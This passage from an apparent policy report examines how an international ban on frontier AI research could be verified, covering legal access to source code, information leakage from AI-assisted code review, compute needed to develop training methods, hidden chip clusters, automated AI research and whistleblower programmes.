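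### What existing law allows

Article 74 of the EU AI Act already lets national authorities demand the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. They must give reasons for the request, and they can get the code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act and have found that tests and documents are not enough.

Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information is insufficient or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

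Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. It is unclear whether any authority has yet obtained source code under Article 74 or 92. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026.

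These powers would do little to help find banned research, because the Act does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, which is when a team would invent a new method. But the Act's requirement that inspectors try less intrusive checks before they ask for code could be a model for escalation.

Some trade agreements, however, limit governments' access to source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars a government from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for the sale or use of another member's software. Regulators may still require it for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure. The main Pacific trade agreement, the CPTPP, has a similar ban that covers only mass-market software and exempts critical infrastructure.

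Reviewing one suspicious training run would probably fit the North American exception. Continuous screening of all the code a company writes might not, because there would be no specific investigation. No trade agreement with such a clause binds both the United States and China, so this would be more of a problem for their allies. A research agreement could include an explicit exception, but it would apply only between countries that had joined.

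### Whether more assurance means more exposure

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information. He describes a loop in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival uncertain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of espionage. His example is from early 1963, when the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States was asking for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

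Daley's article is about monitoring large training runs, and code review should make the problem worse. Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has little to do with civilian industry. A code repository is much more like a fermenter, which might produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and may be in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets.

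Inspectors can gain assurance without exposing more secrets. If ten of a run's 1,000 segments are altered, re-executing 300 segments instead of ten raises the chance of picking an altered one from 10 to 97 per cent. Inspectors learn at most one bit in either case if the sealed machines report only one pass or fail for the whole run. A better reviewing model can reduce exposure, because it mistakenly flags fewer permitted changes for people to open.

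Daley's argument is much stronger where inspectors have to check the reviewing model itself. The obvious way is for people to read a random sample of the code it passed. If they read 20 of 1,000 submissions, each 5,000 characters long, they see up to 800,000 bits, about 500 times as much as the verdicts can reveal. Companies also reveal much more than the verdicts do when they have to open their files to show that an ambiguous result wasn't a violation. Inspectors could reduce the exposure by testing the model on violations planted in code that isn't secret, but they would still have to assume that it works equally well on companies' real code.

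Daley also warns that better AI will extract more information from the same records. Verdicts that look harmless today might become revealing when an analyst combines them with job advertisements, power use and published papers. The limit of 1,585 bits covers only the verdicts, not those other sources. He wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

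### Measuring leaks and detection together

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test each arrangement on the same code and measure how many violations it catches and how many secrets it reveals. Several companies could contribute old repositories that no longer matter commercially. The organisers would plant some unlisted methods in the code. The secrets would be the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about each company's methods, half of them yes.

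Inspectors would then look for the unlisted methods in a reading room, under managed access and with a sealed reviewing model. For each arrangement, a separate team would play a foreign intelligence service. It would receive everything that inspectors were allowed to take away, plus public information about the company, and could propose questions within the rules. A control team would have only the public information. A team that guessed would get about 20 of the 40 facts right, and would get 27 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. If the intelligence team did no better than the control team, the arrangement had probably protected the secrets well. The intelligence teams should also try again some years later with better AI.

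Hardware specialists would need to attack the sealed machines separately, with the physical access that a host government would have. Daley recommends publishing the conclusions of these tests but keeping the details of successful attacks secret. He also wants testing to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades developing the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he doesn't think AI negotiators can wait that long.

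## How much prohibited research would escape inspected machines

A reviewing model in a sealed machine can check only the code that reaches it. Screening covers declared developers, training review covers monitored clusters, and the draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside both. How much banned research would escape review depends on how many chips it takes to develop a new method and whether the method is useful without a large cluster.

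### What past methods took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing behind 36 methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each method, Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, which perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, could repeat them all in less than an hour.

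About half of the methods took less hardware than eight H100s, and about half took fewer operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 10²¹. His list gives these counts:

| Limit | Methods developed within it |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP for all experiments | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² FLOP for all experiments | 24 of 36 |
| Hardware of 8 H100s | 13 of the 23 with known hardware |
| Hardware of 16 H100s | 15 of the 23 with known hardware |

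For 24 of the 36 methods, no single run in the original paper was large enough that the draft would have required anyone to show code.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed ones and much of the later work that confirmed a method on larger models. But researchers use the chips they have, and many could have used fewer. He also left out the methods of closed companies such as OpenAI and everything developers do to a model after its main training.

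The computation used to invent methods is also growing. Excluding methods that needed almost none, Barnett found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and he projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP for 2028. Seven of the eight 2024 methods on his list used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. The finding that half the methods fit on eight H100s covers a decade of research, and the newest methods look much harder to develop on a hidden machine. However, the growth may only mean that rich companies test at full size because they can.

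Methods for dividing training among chips are a special case. Developing one of them took hardly any computation but used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A small group might also overlook a good method because it seems unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, encountered this problem when they tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, accounted for a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency.

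They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their level for 2023, the trend gives the following:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters | 3.7-fold |
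| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole decade's gain at small sizes was less than a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes the result seriously but objects that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. It also argues that better data may explain much of the progress, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data themselves.

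If the result holds, it helps inspectors less than it first seems to. The gap between two common optimisers stayed about the same at every size tested, and so did the benefit of the transformer's later refinements. A hidden group that found a better optimiser on a few chips might therefore reasonably trust it without a large test. 16 H100s can also perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in only nine or ten days, so the chips the draft does not cover could reach a size at which the transformer's estimated advantage is already a factor in the hundreds.

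### From a hidden experiment to a large run

Scher's case for training review depends on three predictions, any of which could be wrong: a group that invents a method on a few hidden chips will need a large cluster, inspectors will be monitoring that cluster, and a reviewer will recognise the method in the code.

Many ideas need to be tested at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. It adds that training with human feedback or for step-by-step reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

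METR (2026) describes the nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. One contribution was the Muon optimiser, which the Chinese developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used in frontier-scale models. Training review would not have detected the contest, but it would have covered the large runs.

The second step depends on finding the large clusters, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 2,048 chips 57 days. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI data centres use.

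Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalent chips and inspectors locate 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for 48 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. Many of these chips would probably be broken or scattered among small owners, but the inspectors could not tell that from the total.

A violator might also try to link many small sets of chips over the internet. The draft already forbids this, but each set could look innocent if inspectors found it alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, based on published experiments, and a resulting change to the draft. The draft would now also require registration of any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale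 model over such a network and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. There would be tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The post summarised a report that MIRI had not yet published, so outsiders could not check the simulation.

Finally, a reviewer has to see the method in the code. Thirty of Barnett's 36 methods change the architecture, the training procedure or how the chips carry out the computation, and nearly all of these would add lines of code that a reviewer could find. Most of the other six concern the choice of data or the size of the model, and might appear in the training code as a changed number or not at all. If Epoch AI is right that data drives much of today's progress, a smaller share of current methods would be visible in the code.

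Review would catch a hidden method only if the method eventually went to a large cluster, inspectors monitored that cluster and the reviewing model recognised the method. If, for illustration, we use invented shares of 50, 90 and 80 per cent for these steps, review would catch 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36 per cent, of hidden methods. A perfect reviewing model would raise this only to 45 per cent, so better software alone would not be enough to catch the rest.

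### When AI systems do the research

A hidden project today needs both chips and experts. Few people can advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency could notice if several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a hidden project will need only the chips. Inspectors would then lose one of their best ways to find a project that never submits code.

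AI agents can already do some of this work on small machines. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11 per cent faster. The code was only 630 lines long and far simpler than a frontier company's.

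METR found more modest abilities when it gave six models the speedrun task, starting from a record set in March 2026. It estimated how much one could spend on each agent before human researchers became the cheaper source of progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Newer models seem to do better. In Prime Intellect's version of the contest, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while the later Fable 5 closed 82 per cent in under nine days.

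These results may exaggerate what a hidden group could do. METR warns that the models may have seen relevant ideas in their training data, and recalling a published trick is much easier than inventing one. In a separate post on measuring AI's contributions to research, METR (2026) says that reports of these contributions favour successes. Agents working on the speedrun can also check a single score after every attempt, whereas AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports poor performance on less well-defined problems. If agents did half of a project's work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only about twice as fast.

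Replacing human researchers with AI also uses chips. A group with 16 H100s would have to divide them between running the AI researchers and running their experiments.

### Whether computing limits automated research

If thousands of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, a small hidden site could achieve a great deal. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model is

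ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research computing, *H* the number of staff, *w* their pay and *r* the price of computing. The value σ measures how readily a company replaces one with the other as prices change. Above 1, chips and researchers can stand in for each other. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing.

This model gave an estimate of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model, which require more computing as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two versions imply opposite answers for a hidden group, and the data are too limited to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing.

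DeepSeek's history supports both sides. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that V3 needed about an eleventh of the chip-hours of a comparable Llama model, on weaker chips, and concludes that hardware controls cannot completely stop improvement. But it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computing would make important methods harder to discover as well as to use. Epoch AI leans towards the view that computing is a strong bottleneck, but thinks automated researchers might overcome it.

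*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing, which is roughly the position of a hidden group that cannot safely buy more chips. In the paper's model, this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising. On those numbers, a hidden group could improve its methods but should expect its progress to slow, at least for now. The estimate comes from companies with enormous clusters, so it may be too high for a group with few chips.

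### Finding projects that submit no code

Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find hidden projects. He would offer informants anonymity, money and asylum for their families. He models this on a programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

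Automation would make whistleblowing a less reliable way to detect secret projects, because they would need fewer staff. If each person in a project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent, for a staff of 200. For a staff of ten, it would be about 10 per cent. Even the 87 per cent figure may be too high, because the people running a secret project would choose loyal staff and watch them. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about fifteen years before a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed its scale.

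Intelligence agencies can look for chip rentals, unusual hiring and suspicious payments, and intercept communications. They can also read what researchers publish, as the IAEA does in its nuclear work. But Scher concedes that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

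Interviews and searches work better once there is a suspect. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may find records of them. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country issue the warrants, to prevent both tip-offs and foreign overreach. MIRI proposes letting the United States and China inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and a search of one small site might reveal its links to others. Nobody knows whether a powerful state would admit the inspectors, and the same is true of challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

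### From a tip to a code review

A tip can make code review much more effective, because it gives the reviewing model something specific to look for. Suppose an engineer reports that a secret group has invented an optimiser, and explains how it works. The authority could add the engineer's description to the reviewing model's instructions and check every training run approved since the group began. The companies would supply their stored code, and the fingerprints lodged earlier would show whether anyone had altered it. The rule against reviewing unchanged code twice would need an exception for such cases.

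If the optimiser turned up at the translation company, inspectors could ask where it came from. The version history might show months of failed attempts by the company's own staff, or it might show the finished code appearing in a single afternoon. Such a sudden appearance would suggest that somebody had brought the code in from outside, and would justify interviews and perhaps a search. Review could also produce the first lead, for example if two unrelated companies submitted the same unlisted method within a few weeks.

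Tips can be mistaken or malicious, and some might come from competitors. A second automated review reveals little about a company's work if inspectors see only the verdict, so the authority could order one on weak evidence. It should require stronger evidence before searching a building or opening a company's files.

### Measuring the gap

AI companies hold the best evidence on how small a useful experiment can be. For each method in a current model, they could report the smallest run that showed the benefit, the largest test before they adopted it, and the computing they used on alternatives that failed. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about the last of these. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

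An experiment could test Scher's argument. Several teams, some with AI agents and some without, would each spend six months looking for better training methods on 16 H100s. Independent researchers would then test the methods on a large cluster. With 100 methods, they could estimate to within about ten percentage points what share still worked. They should include methods that looked useless in the small tests, since some of those might work at scale. Governments would have to run the experiment before a ban took effect, or under strict secrecy, because it would produce the knowledge that the agreement is meant to restrict.

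Estimating the number of hidden chips requires separate evidence. Governments could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that inspectors have physically located, then investigate a random sample of the missing ones. They could also have a friendly team set up a few secret sites, then record how many the intelligence agencies find and how long it takes.
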